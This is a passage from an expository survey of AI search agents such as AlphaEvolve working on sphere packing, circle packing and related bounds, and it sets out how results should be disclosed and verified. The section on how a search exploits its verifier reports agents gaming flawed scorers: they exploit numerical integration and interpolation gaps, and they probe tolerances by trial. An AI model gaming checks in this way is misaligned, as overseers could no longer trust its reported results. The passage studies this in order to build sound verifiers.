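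| 11 | 0.11169 | 0.10672529 | 0.10672201 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 0.08378 | 0.07971177 | 0.0797066 | 0.006% |
| 13 | 0.06248 | 0.06016444 | 0.06012103 | 0.072% |
| 14 | 0.04637 | 0.04506122 | 0.04501031 | 0.113% |
| 15 | 0.03425 | 0.03375644 | 0.03372585 | 0.091% |
| 16 | 0.0252 | 0.02499441 | 0.02492121 | 0.293% |

Between 80% and 85% of the products in the agent's programs had not appeared in the human programs, and the products it used most often had low degree. Tutunov and colleagues also let the agent vary the minimum distance, which mathematicians had fixed at 1. This can help a little in practice because the functions come from a limited set of polynomials. In principle it should make no difference, since enlarging a whole packing leaves its density unchanged and only the ratio of the two distances matters.

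The gains are small next to what the human idea achieved. In dimension 12, moving from pairs to triples lowered the bound by 4.9%, and the agent lowered it by a further 0.006%. Dimension 8, where the answer is known, is a useful test. The agent's bound there was 0.2536695134, five billionths above the true density of 0.2536695079 and closer than the three-point bound of 2022. (The paper lists the Cohn–Elkies bound for this dimension as 0.2536670, which must be a misprint, because it is lower than the density of an actual packing.)

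Nobody appears to have published lower figures for general packings in dimensions 5 to 7 or 9 to 16. *Improved lattice-packing bounds in small dimensions* (Zubrilina, 2026) goes below the 2022 three-point bounds in dimensions 11 to 16, but only for lattice packings. Its argument relies on the sum of two lattice points also being a lattice point, which restricts how many short vectors can occur together. A non-lattice packing could still be denser than the new bounds allow, so they don't replace the records for general packings.

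*The sphere packing problem in dimension 4 and the twenty-four-cell conjecture* (Bhattacharjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) may have settled dimension 4. It gives a proof that the highest density is π²/16, about 0.6169, which a known lattice achieves. If the proof is correct, the agent's 0.6361 was about 3% too high and its record is obsolete.

Their proof considers the region of space closer to one sphere's centre than to any other centre. With spheres of radius 1, it shows that this region always has volume at least 8. A four-dimensional unit ball has volume π²/2, so the packing density is at most π²/16. The proof splits into cases by how many spheres touch the central one. For up to 22, a short estimate gives a volume of at least 8.046. For 24, the largest number possible, the arrangement must be the one in the lattice. There was no earlier approach to the remaining case, 23. In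 that case, the volume bound follows if a certain sum over pairs of touching spheres is at least 0.092855, and a semidefinite certificate proves that the sum is at least 0.0929.

Lean's kernel has checked several of the finite parts, including the certificate for 23 spheres, but not the reasoning that joins them, which runs through a paper of more than 140 pages. The proof in the September 2026 preprint is therefore only partly computer-checked, and 0.6361 remains the figure to use for anyone not yet convinced by the rest.

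### Where the Cohn–Elkies method stops

When an agent searches for better Cohn–Elkies functions, its bound will improve for a while and then level off. The agent can't tell from the score whether it has failed to find a better function or whether none exists. Settling this requires a lower bound on what the method can achieve, and an agent produced some such bounds in September 2026.

The argument turns Poisson summation around. Suppose someone finds an identity of the form

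f(0) + (a weighted sum of values of f at distance s or more) = c·f̂(0) + (a weighted sum of values of f̂),

valid for every suitable f, in which all the weights are zero or positive. A Cohn–Elkies function makes the first sum negative or zero and the second positive or zero, so f(0) ≥ c·f̂(0). No function can then give a bound based on a ratio below c. A lattice provides such an identity, but the weights may also come from a computation with no lattice behind it. Rupert Li showed in 2022 how to find them by solving a finite problem.

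*Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improved Li's values in four dimensions. The agent, also called Épi, is built around a language model and works over several days, keeping branches, notes and failed approaches between sessions. In each dimension it produced a vector of weights that anyone can check in exact arithmetic. In dimension 10, the floor rose from a density of 0.1062 to 0.1439.

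The table converts its results to densities and puts them between the bounds already given.

| Dimension | Best Cohn–Elkies function | No such function can go below | Actual density is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.19456 | 0.19145 | 0.19113 |
| 10 | 0.14759 | 0.14391 | 0.14342 |
| 11 | 0.11169 | 0.10877 | 0.10673 |
| 13 | 0.06248 | 0.06050 | 0.06017 |

In dimensions 10 and 11, the floor is above the 2022 three-point upper bound, by 0.35% and 1.92%. The true density is therefore lower than any upper bound the Cohn–Elkies method can prove, so even a perfect choice of function would not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues draw this conclusion only for those two dimensions, but the same comparison also gives gaps of about 0.2% in dimension 9 and 0.6% in dimension 13.

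These floors help check other claims. If an agent reports a Cohn–Elkies function that proves a density bound below 0.1439 in dimension 10, we can tell without reading its code that it has made a mistake, most likely in testing the signs. The floors also limit how much the bounds can still improve. In dimension 10, the best known function gives a bound within 2.5% of the best that any such function could give.

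### High dimensions

For large dimensions d, mathematicians compare bounds on packing density by their exponential rate. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein proved in 1978 that the density is at most about 2^(−0.5990d), and nobody improved the exponent until August 2026, when OpenAI did so with an internal version of its Astra model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes new upper bounds "down to the Cohn–Elkies threshold", and Vanoni, Guo and Torquato (2026), in *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound*, give their rate as 2^(−0.6044d).

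The threshold is the best rate the Cohn–Elkies method can reach. With f(0) = f̂(0), the bound is the volume of a ball of radius s/2. If s grows like ρ√d, that volume shrinks like (ρ√(2πe)/2)^d, and a rate of 0.6044 corresponds to ρ of about 0.318, which is 1/π to three digits. The simple polynomials in the earlier calculation give a squared radius of (d + 2)/(2π), so they only reach ρ of about 0.399. Cohn and colleagues had proved that polynomials times a bell curve can improve only up to a limit in high dimensions unless their degree grows in proportion to d. Tuning a handful of coefficients, which search agents do well, could therefore never have reached the threshold. Reaching it took a proof about a sequence of functions, one for each dimension.

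The improvement in the exponent is small, but its effect grows with dimension, and in dimension 1,000 the new rate is about forty times lower than the old one. OpenAI's staff estimated that the model's work on all ten results in the release cost roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also wrote Lean certificates, though credit for parts of the release was disputed. The sign problem had also advanced by November 2026. *Fourier inequalities and sign uncertainty II* (Edwin, 2026) treats the asymptotic behaviour of the problem's constant as resolved.

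AI has also contributed to lower bounds, which prove that dense packings exist. Hermann Minkowski's classical bound guarantees a density of about 2^(−d), and for decades improvements only multiplied it by slowly growing factors. Aubrun (2026), in *Sphere Packings in Higher Dimension (after Boaz Klartag)*, surveys the most important recent improvement, a factor proportional to d², and points to an AI-generated argument that gains a further factor of log log d in infinitely many dimensions. Gargava, Gröbner and Simkin (2026), in *A cyclotomic gluing construction for lattice sphere packings*, extended this result in October to every sufficiently large dimension. The log log d factor grows very slowly, reaching only about 2.6 at a million dimensions.

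The upper and lower bounds therefore remain exponentially far apart. In dimension 1,000, 2^(−0.6044d) exceeds 2^(−d) by a factor of roughly 10¹¹⁹. Salvatore Torquato and Frank Stillinger conjectured that disordered packings reach a density between the two, about 2^(−0.7787d). Vanoni and colleagues show that no radial Cohn–Elkies function can rule out such packings in high dimensions, so refuting the conjecture would take a different kind of upper bound.

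## How much the human framing of a problem contributes

In the sign uncertainty problem, someone has to choose the family of functions an agent will search, and this choice can matter more than the search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* reports a direct test. With AlphaEvolve's four Hermite terms, every method the researchers tried matched its bound of 0.3521, which improved on the older bound by 0.0002. With eight terms and the same $20 budget, every method reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation gained roughly twenty times as much as searching had.

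Problem framing is what people supply before a search starts. It has six main parts, and a researcher can test each one by changing it while keeping the others fixed.

| What people supply | Example | A test of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | 67 problems, most of them easy to restate as a search | Run the agent on a list that somebody else drew up, and report every attempt |
| Formulation | Replacing a ratio of distances by a single variable to minimise | Give the old and new versions to the same methods with the same budget |
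| Score | Distances between cylinders instead of a count of touching pairs | Rerun with the plain count |
| Starting object | The seed solver in the $28 circle-packing run | Score it before the first call to the model, then rerun from a trivial start |
| Hints | A target value, or the name of a useful method | Remove the hints one at a time, with several runs for each version |
| Search space | The number of Hermite terms | Narrow or widen it, and see whether all methods shift together |

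### Formulation, search space and score

The study that ran the Hermite test compared three methods: ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve; repeatedly asking a language model for a program and keeping the best; and doing the same while also showing the model a few earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. The study also gave all three methods deliberately worse search spaces. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three stopped at a sum of radii of 2.514 for 26 circles, well short of the usual 2.636, because good packings contain circles with radii of about 0.13. When the Erdős minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, was limited to functions with only ten steps, all three stopped at 0.3824, against a best known value of 0.3809.

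When very different methods stop at the same number, the search space probably sets that limit, and credit for a later improvement belongs largely to whoever enlarged the space. This holds only if the budget is big enough for every method to reach the limit, and $20 was often too little. For the kissing number in dimension 11, the three methods found arrangements of 402 to 438 vectors, while AlphaEvolve, whose budget and background knowledge are not public, had found 593.

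In most runs, people also choose the score. Georgiev and colleagues could have scored their cylinder problem by counting touching pairs and ruling out any illegal arrangement. Seven cylinders form 21 pairs, so the count takes at most 22 values, and nearly every small movement leaves it unchanged. A smooth score changes with every movement. Two infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, so one could add up (d − 2)² over all pairs, where d is the distance between the axes. The total is 0.21 if every pair misses by 0.1 and 2,100 if every pair misses by 10, while the count is zero in both cases. Georgiev and colleagues report that their search went better with the distances, but they give no figures for the difference.

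A smooth score can mislead a search too. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes saw the search drift towards trivial solutions that happened to be stable, and they had to redesign the verifier to steer it away. Agents can now do some of this redesign themselves. On EinsteinArena, an agent replaced the platform's overlap score for 594 vectors with a sum of squares, which led to the exact arrangement. A log that shows who wrote the score is therefore more useful than assuming that people did.

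### Starting programs and hints

ShinkaEvolve comes with an expert prompt for packing 26 circles. It gives the best known sum of the radii as 2.635, recommends circles of different sizes with larger ones in the middle, and names standard software routines that can optimise the radii once the centres are fixed. The last hint resembles the linear-programming step in the $28 run's seed solver.

With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs. With a prompt that contained little more than the task and a function for checking packings, it did so in one run out of three. This is weak evidence that the prompt made a difference, because if the two prompts were equally good, four successes in six runs would still split this way about one time in five.

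The same expert prompt made the two simple methods worse. Repeated sampling reached 2.626 with it and 2.632 without, and the method that shows earlier programs reached 2.621 with it and 2.6359 without. The researchers suspect that the prompt was written by watching ShinkaEvolve fail and adding advice against its mistakes, which would be of little use to a method that makes different ones. The same prompt may therefore help some systems more than others.

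Code in the prompt can help more than advice. In an earlier version of the work, repeated sampling found ShinkaEvolve's packing within 1,000 programs when the prompt included a function that computes the best radii exactly. Without that function, 2,000 programs were not enough. Describing such a run only as "a simple prompt and 1,000 samples" leaves out much of the reason it succeeded.

### The Nikodym experiment

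Georgiev and colleagues used Nikodym sets to test the effect of a hint. These sets are made of points from a q × q grid whose coordinates come from a finite field, a number system with q elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. A set is Nikodym if every point of the grid, in the set or not, lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. The whole grid is a Nikodym set, and the aim is to find one that leaves out as many points as possible.

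The experiment used fields where q is the square of a prime p. For these fields, mathematicians had already proved that at most q^(3/2) + 1 points can be left out, and they had constructions within about q log q of this limit.

In the first run, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve no hints, and its best constructions left out only about q log q points. In a second run, they told it that a set of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible, where O(q log q) is a correction of at most a constant times q log q. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a small constant times q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several different constructions that matched the size in the hint.

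For p = 101, the grid has about 104 million points. If the unstated constants are 1, the unaided agent left out about 94,000 points, while about 940,000 could be left out according to the hint.

Besides setting a target, the hint showed that the search had stalled far from the best answer, which the agent could not tell from the score. The score was the size of the set as a share of the grid, averaged over many values of q. At p = 101, the unaided construction would score about 0.999 and the hinted one about 0.991. An agent that sees 0.999 cannot know whether 0.991 is possible, and may spend the rest of the run refining the wrong kind of construction.

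Second, the formula contains clues about the construction. Since q = p², the main saving q^(3/2) equals p³, which suggests using the smaller field of p elements that sits inside the larger one. One curve defined with its help is

xᵖ⁺¹ + yᵖ⁺¹ = 1,

which has p³ − p points in the grid. Through each of its points runs a tangent, a line that meets the curve nowhere else. So if a person leaves out the whole curve, every point on it still has the line it needs. Most points off the curve do not, because nearly every line through them hits the curve somewhere. But each of them lies on about p tangents, and a tangent becomes usable once its point of contact is back in the set. It is enough to put back a random selection of the curve's points, in a proportion of a few times (log q)/p. With high probability, every point off the curve then has a usable tangent. The repair costs about p³ × (log q)/p =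 q log q points, which is the correction term in the hint.

Someone who knows finite geometry could therefore infer from the formula that the construction starts with a curve over the smaller field and then applies a random repair. The training data of the language model inside AlphaEvolve may have included such constructions, in which case the hint helped it recall the right one. The agent still had to write a program that worked for many values of q without being given the curve.

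The experiment is limited evidence. Georgiev and colleagues describe one comparison without saying how many runs each side had, and results vary from run to run. A third version, in which the agent learned only that much smaller sets exist, would separate the effect of knowing that the search had stalled from the effect of the formula. Georgiev and colleagues could also give this hint only because the answer was already in the literature. On an open problem, people can only guess at the formula, though prompts often include the best known value as a target.

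In another run, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve hints from a relevant paper and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction as code. It did so after a few hundred iterations, and improved the construction slightly with tricks that happen to work for small primes. Judged by score alone, this would have counted as a new best result.

### Experts and other users

The hint experiment fits a broader observation in the same study, where Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when the user was an expert on the problem. Insightful advice in the prompt almost always improved the result significantly. The agent tended to keep the basic idea of the advice and get as much as it could out of it, so a poor idea could limit the result. The researchers also got better at prompting with practice.

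This is the judgement of four people with long experience of the system, including the mathematician Terence Tao, and it deserves weight, but they publish no scores comparing experts with non-experts. A proper test would give several people from each group the same problem, agent and budget. Comparing only their prompts would miss other ways experts may get better results, such as writing a better scoring function, spotting a loophole sooner or knowing when to stop a run.

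On the autocorrelation problem, AlphaEvolve combined human expertise with its own search. Specialists had developed a method, similar to Newton's method for solving equations, that picks a promising direction in which to change a function and then moves the best distance along it. After the researchers told AlphaEvolve about this method, the agent wrote the search routines that produced its bound of 1.5032, an improvement on its own 1.5053 from May 2025. The hint may not explain the whole improvement, because the two efforts may have differed in other ways. Damek Davis later tried a range of optimisation methods on the problem and could not improve the result, so the agent had added something that was hard to get by other means.

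People may also contribute after the run. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The researchers replaced these by hand with simpler surfaces and added random choices. The resulting construction was better than the agent's and improved the best known bound in every dimension from three upward. A single entry in a list of records would not show that people developed the record-holding construction from the agent's starting idea.

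### About 4,000 problems and one prompt each

People have less to frame when the problem is an open conjecture, because it already has an exact statement, a proof is judged only on whether it is correct, and the search space is every possible argument. OpenAI's October 2026 release is the largest test so far of what a model can do with so little human framing. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups.

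OpenAI says that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Scientific American reporting carried in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) says "most". The Navier–Stokes solution a month earlier took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the new results took an average of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

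This is strong evidence that detailed expert advice on each problem is no longer necessary. Preparing 4,000 problems at three hours each, in line with the AlphaEvolve study, would have taken one person about six years of full-time work, so OpenAI probably produced most of its prompts in bulk.

The wording of the prompts still matters, and OpenAI published them for only ten results, fewer than 3%. A prompt might just state the conjecture, or it might also say that a proof exists or whether the conjecture is true, which would reveal the same kind of information as the Nikodym hint. Outsiders cannot test different wordings because they have no access to the model. Somebody could also have submitted "a single prompt" many times and kept the best answer.

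One exception to this description is the release's most celebrated result, which shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's own account, it did not come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours of computing.

People also chose the problems, which affects every success rate. The 372 results amount to about 9% of the problems posed. OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%, so it claims to have fully solved about 6% of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues point out that the company had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The two figures need not conflict, since easier problems give a higher rate, but nobody can compare them without knowing how OpenAI chose each set of problems.

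Even so, the October release is a better guide to what OpenAI's models can do than the company's ten results of August, because the number of problems attempted is known. Willison (2026) remarked at the time of the August results that OpenAI had given the cost of its successes without saying how many attempts had failed. In September theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an unconfirmed rumour on Mastodon that the team had tried around 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%.

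According to OpenAI, human involvement has also been falling. In February 2026 the company attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems for AI systems, with people manually interacting with the models. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) says the company later added an appendix of prompt patterns that simulate those interactions. These help readers understand the process, but they can't replace the messages people actually sent.

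### What to disclose

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, at the Institute for Advanced Study, published recommendations a week before OpenAI's release, after more than 600 mathematicians answered its survey. For each result, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks laboratories to name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. For bulk releases, it also asks for a document explaining how the laboratory chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. OpenAI says it drew on this advice. It published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results but declined the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use.

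The recommendations concern proofs from large laboratories. Searches for constructions need a few more items, because a score or a starting program can contain as much help as a prompt. A reader who wants to divide the credit between people and agent needs the following:

- How the team chose the problem, and how many comparable problems it tried. One success in one attempt and one in fifty are different results.
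- Every prompt in full, with any attached papers or code and every later message. One of Anthropic's prompts for its cryptography work, which Willison quotes, begins "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The "again" suggests that somebody had already asked for this once.
- What the agent could look up during the run.
- The starting program or object, with its score before the first call to the model.
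- The code for the score and the limits of the search space, along with earlier versions that the team gave up and the reason for each change.
- All runs on the problem, including the failed ones, with the model, time and cost of each. If the published run was the best of forty, readers should know that.
- Human edits, both during the run and afterwards. The agent's raw output should appear next to the final version, so that a reader can see whether people corrected the spelling or replaced the central construction.
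- Where the model is still available, at least three runs without the hints, with the same budget as the published run.

Such records matter for careers as well as for judging agents. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry prepared in October, recommends that universities adapt their incentives as the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work changes. It also recommends that large collaborations credit their participants. Someone who finds the right score for an old problem that an agent then solves will have trouble claiming that credit if only the final object is published.

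## Checking that a construction is valid

A construction proves a bound only if it meets every condition of the problem, no matter who supplied the ideas behind it. A reader can check that it does without trusting or even understanding the search that found it, because the construction is usually a finite list of numbers. The check has five steps.

1. Obtain the raw coordinates at full length.
2. Write a new verifier from the statement of the problem, without consulting the developers' code.
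3. Recompute the score and every condition with many more digits than the search used.
4. Set every tolerance to zero, and repair the object if it now fails.
5. Replace rounded arithmetic with fractions or intervals, so that the computation amounts to a proof.

You can often stop after step 4 if you only want to know whether to take a record seriously, but you also need step 5 to use the bound in a theorem.

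### Coordinates and a fresh verifier

A picture and a score are not enough to check a construction, and published coordinates may be less precise than the ones the search found. The first AlphaEvolve paper gave circle packings with truncated values because the existing lists of records had only three decimals. Georgiev and colleagues note that later work by others refined the published packing in further decimal places.

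Rerunning the developers' own verifier repeats any mistake in it. In one of AlphaEvolve's problems, the goal is to minimize the largest absolute value of a function's convolution with itself, relative to the squared area under the function. The function is defined on an interval of length 1/2 and may take negative values. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 1.4581 to 1.4557. But its code found the largest signed value before taking the absolute value, so it missed large negative values. For a function with two steps of heights 3 and −2, the convolution is 9, −12 and 4 at its corners, so the code would use 9 instead of 12.

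*ThetaEvolve* reports that the step functions behind the scores of 1.4557 and 1.4581 do substantially worse under the correct formula. Its own best score with a corrected verifier was 1.4930. Running the published code to check 1.4557 would have confirmed the incorrect score.

A new verifier needs testing too, first on a case with a known answer. The largest possible sum of radii for two circles in a unit square is 2 − √2, so the verifier should accept a sum of 0.5857 and reject 0.5859. It should also reject deliberately invalid objects, such as a packing in which a coordinate of one circle's centre is "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. Every "less than" comparison with this value is false, so a verifier that rejects a packing when it finds a distance less than the sum of two radii will accept that circle at any size. A verifier that accepts a packing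 only when every required inequality is true will reject it.

### Recomputing with more digits

Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits and stores most decimals inexactly. Suppose circles of radius 0.1 and 0.2 have centres exactly 0.3 apart. The circles touch, which the rules allow. But a computer calculates the sum of the radii as 0.30000000000000004 and reports an overlap. Tolerances exist largely to prevent such false alarms. Using more digits is safer because it makes the error smaller.

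Peng checked a packing of 203 equal spheres in a cube with a separate program that read the saved coordinates. It recalculated the conditions for all 20,503 pairs of spheres and all 1,218 combinations of a sphere and a wall in 100-digit arithmetic, and found no violations. The radius improves in the seventh decimal place, and the rounding errors are about ninety places further along, so there is no practical reason to doubt the record.

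A numerical check is convincing when the smallest slack, the narrowest margin by which any condition holds, is much larger than the rounding error. For example, if the smallest slack is 10⁻³⁰ and the errors are around 10⁻⁹⁷, the errors are too small to change the result. A report that a program found no violations should therefore include the smallest slack. If it is zero or close to the rounding error, the check is inconclusive.

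### What a tolerance is worth for 26 circles

Xin and colleagues compare EurekAgent's 2.635999 for 26 circles with an earlier AI result of 2.635986, a claimed gain of 0.000013. Both results were scored with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

The simplest repair is to shrink every radius by 10⁻⁶. This guarantees a valid packing however the original used the tolerance, because the smaller circles lie inside the square and do not overlap. It reduces the sum of the radii by 26 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.000026, twice the claimed gain, to 2.635973. The best packing found without any tolerance has a sum of 2.635983, so the repaired packing is not a record.

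The same repair is enough when the lead is larger. ThetaEvolve's packing scored 2.6359857 with the tolerance. Subtracting 0.000026 gives 2.6359597, which still beats AlphaEvolve's 2.6358628.

Shrinking by the full tolerance is more than a packing needs, so failing this test does not show that EurekAgent's packing is worse than the known one. A closer argument gives the exact value of the tolerance. Let ε be the tolerance and take any packing of n circles that the verifier accepts. Subtract ε/2 from every radius. Circles that overlapped by at most ε no longer overlap, and no circle sticks out by more than ε/2, so all of them fit in a square with sides 1 + ε. The argument also works in reverse. Anyone who starts with a valid packing of the larger square and adds ε/2 to each radius gets a packing that the verifier accepts. If S is the best possible sum without tolerance, the best possible score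 with it is therefore

(1 + ε)S + nε/2.

Putting the best known packing into this formula, with n = 26 and ε = 10⁻⁶, gives 2.6359987, which is 2.635999 to six decimals.

| Packing of 26 circles | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| Best known, no tolerance | 2.6359831 |
| Best known, enlarged by one part in a million | 2.6359857 |
| Best known, using all of the 10⁻⁶ tolerance | 2.6359987 |
| ThetaEvolve, as scored with the tolerance | 2.6359857 |
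| EurekAgent, as scored with the tolerance | 2.635999 |

Under the same verifier, the best known packing would match ThetaEvolve's reported score by using a little of the tolerance, and EurekAgent's by using all of it. The whole gain may therefore come from the tolerance. EurekAgent may still have found a better packing if its circles used only part of the tolerance.

Subtracting half a millionth from each radius and dividing every length by 1.000001 gives a valid packing. The reported score has only six decimals, so the new sum could be anywhere from 2.6359828 to 2.6359839. That range includes the record, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether the valid packing beats it. The coordinates would settle this, and Xin and colleagues have released their results.

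The next step is to list which circles touch each other or the sides, because these contacts determine the packing. If EurekAgent's packing has the same 78 contacts and the same sum of radii as the best known one, it is the known packing. A valid packing with different contacts and a sum above 2.635983084918 would be a new record.

ShinkaEvolve's developers make such detective work unnecessary by publishing two scores, one with their tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and one with none.

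### Proof by fractions and intervals

A 100-digit recomputation gives excellent evidence, but it still compares rounded numbers. A proof must also guarantee that rounding did not change the outcome of any comparison. Peng therefore calls the result a high-precision numerical verification, not an interval-arithmetic proof. Even a forty-digit check would have missed the overlap of about 10⁻⁵⁰ in EinsteinArena's unfinished arrangement of 594 vectors.

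Calculating with fractions avoids rounding. Agarwal's exact check of a 26-circle packing starts from centres and radii with 50 digits after the decimal point, and it compares squared distances to avoid square roots. Multiplying all the coordinates and radii by 10⁵⁰ turns every condition into a comparison of whole numbers, most of them about a hundred digits long, which a computer can calculate exactly. To prepare an approximate packing for this check, a checker can compute the centres and radii to sixty digits, round each number to fifty, and shrink every radius by 10⁻⁴⁸ to cover the rounding. This lowers the sum of the radii by less than 10⁻⁴⁶.

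The same idea shows that Peng's check is close to a proof. If the saved coordinates have forty digits, their squares have just over eighty, so 100-digit decimal arithmetic can compute squared distances without rounding. As long as the program compares those squared distances instead of taking square roots, its answer is exact.

Some objects are given in whole numbers from the start. Kamenetsky describes each vector of the 48-dimensional lattice by a row of integers, scaled so that the shortest vectors have a squared length of 6. Two normalised vectors then have an inner product of at most 1/3 exactly when the inner product of the scaled vectors, a whole number, is at most 2. Testing this involves no rounding, even with millions of pairs.

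Fractions are not enough when a condition involves numbers such as √2 or π. Interval arithmetic replaces each of these numbers with a range that certainly contains it, so every calculation produces a range that certainly contains the true result. For example, two circles of radius 0.29 in opposite corners of the unit square have centres 0.42 × √2 apart, and they don't overlap if this distance is at least 0.58. Since √2 is between 1.41 and 1.42, the distance is between 0.5922 and 0.5964, so the circles don't overlap.

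√2 lies in [1.41, 1.42], because 1.41² < 2 < 1.42².

0.42 × √2 therefore lies in [0.5922, 0.5964].

Every number in the second range is above 0.58, so the circles do not overlap. When a computer rounds the ends of a range, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the true value stays inside the range.

An interval calculation can also be inconclusive. With a radius of 0.2929, the centres are 0.4142 × √2 apart, and the same range for √2 puts this distance between 0.5840 and 0.5882. The circles avoid overlapping only if the distance is at least 0.5858, which lies inside that range. Narrowing √2 to [1.41421, 1.41422] gives a distance of at most 0.58577, which proves that the circles overlap. If the radius is exactly 1 − √2/2, the circles touch, and no range of positive width for √2 can prove that they don't overlap, so the check has to use algebra.

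Agarwal's upper bound uses both methods. To enclose π, the program writes it as a combination of alternating series, whose successive partial sums fall on either side of the true value. It then represents each side of an inequality as a range with fractions as endpoints and compares the ranges. In two of the main lists of inequalities, six cases are exact equalities, which Agarwal proves by algebra.

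Rounding can also make a program reject a valid construction. This is a minor problem for a single construction, because whoever found it can shrink the circles slightly and submit it again. It is much more serious when a program is supposed to list every possibility. Earlier researchers had used computers to list the rigid arrangements of a few equal balls in three dimensions, hoping to find how many pairs can touch. Strachan (2026), in *The number of touching pairs of congruent sphere packings in Euclidean 3-space*, points out that rounding errors may have left those lists incomplete. The arrangements still gave good lower bounds, but the upper bounds remained unproved for six or more balls.

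Strachan avoided coordinates by recording only which balls touch, then identified small patterns of contacts that cannot occur and searched through the remaining patterns by computer. This proved that n balls can have at most 3n − 6 touching pairs for n from 6 to 9. For six, seven and eight balls, Strachan's lists agree with an earlier one made with rounded arithmetic, which was correct but could not be relied on until then.

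### How a search exploits its verifier

Small flaws in a verifier matter more when a search uses it than when a person checks one construction, because a search keeps whatever scores highest. If a verifier greatly overrates one candidate in a million, a person who submits one candidate will almost never submit an overrated one, but a search that tries ten million will probably end with one. This can happen even if nobody designed the search to exploit the flaw.

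Georgiev and colleagues describe several cases, including the first problem they tried, which asked for a function that overlaps strongly with every copy of itself shifted by up to 1. They let AlphaEvolve propose any formula, and the verifier estimated the integrals numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimate wrong and earned an impossibly high score. For example, if the program samples the function at a narrow spike, it counts the spike as if it filled the gap to the next sample point. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with bounded heights and steps of fixed width, whose integrals are finite sums.

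In another problem, the verifier had a geometric flaw. The task is to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a large network with a given share of its possible edges. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, each plotted as a point on a graph of triangles against edges. The verifier joined the points with straight lines and gave higher scores for a smaller area under the lines. But the true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line can pass below it. A network with half of all possible edges needs no triangles, and one with two thirds needs at least 22.2% of possible triangles. Halfway between, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is about 11.9%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

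The researchers noticed because the score was better than a proven optimum. Any published bound in the other direction can reveal an error in the same way. For 26 circles, a sum above 2.717 would mean that the verifier or the proof of the upper bound is wrong.

The researchers repaired the verifier by using a proven limit on how steep the curve can be. The minimum share of triangles never falls as edges are added, and it rises by at most three times the increase in the share of edges. Each network therefore bounds the true curve from above, with a horizontal line to its left and a line of slope 3 to its right. At the halfway point in the example, the two networks now give a bound of 22.2%, which is loose but correct. Adding more networks tightens it. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the right curve.

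Protecting the verifier's code prevents tampering, but it doesn't fix a gap in what the verifier measures. ThetaEvolve's programs write their solutions to a file, and a verifier they can't change reads it. EurekAgent also keeps its verifier out of its agents' reach, but the agents could submit packings and see their scores, so they could discover by trial that slightly larger circles still passed.

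### Between the sample points

A small function shows how a verifier leaks when it tests only at sample points whether a function is positive. Take

f(x) = (x − 0.25)² − 0.0004

on the interval from 0 to 1, and test it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The smallest value found is 0.0021, at 0.2 and 0.3, so f passes. But it is negative for every x between 0.23 and 0.27. A search that gains score by pushing a function downwards will tend to push it down exactly there, where the verifier cannot detect it.

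People often start by testing more points, which makes a false pass less likely. For one polynomial problem, Georgiev and colleagues sampled values on a fine mesh during the search and checked the final polynomials on a finer one. Any mesh still leaves gaps, so the check can miss a narrow enough dip between mesh points.

A bound on the derivative can rule out negative values between samples. The slope of f is 2(x − 0.25), which is at most 1.5 in absolute value on the interval. Every x is within 0.05 of a sample, so f(x) can be at most 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 lower than at the nearest sample. The verifier should therefore accept only if every sampled value is at least 0.075. The function f fails this test because its value at 0.2 is 0.0021.

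The test may also reject a function that is positive everywhere, so the verifier has to be able to refine its mesh. Add 0.001 to f to get

g(x) = (x − 0.25)² + 0.0006,

which is never below 0.0006. With samples a distance h apart, g can fall by at most 0.75h between a sample and the nearest points, so a spacing of 0.0008 is small enough. Dividing the interval into 1,250 equal parts proves that g is nowhere negative. The proof needs exact or interval arithmetic at the samples and a proven bound on the slope. An estimate of the slope from the same samples would miss the same dip.

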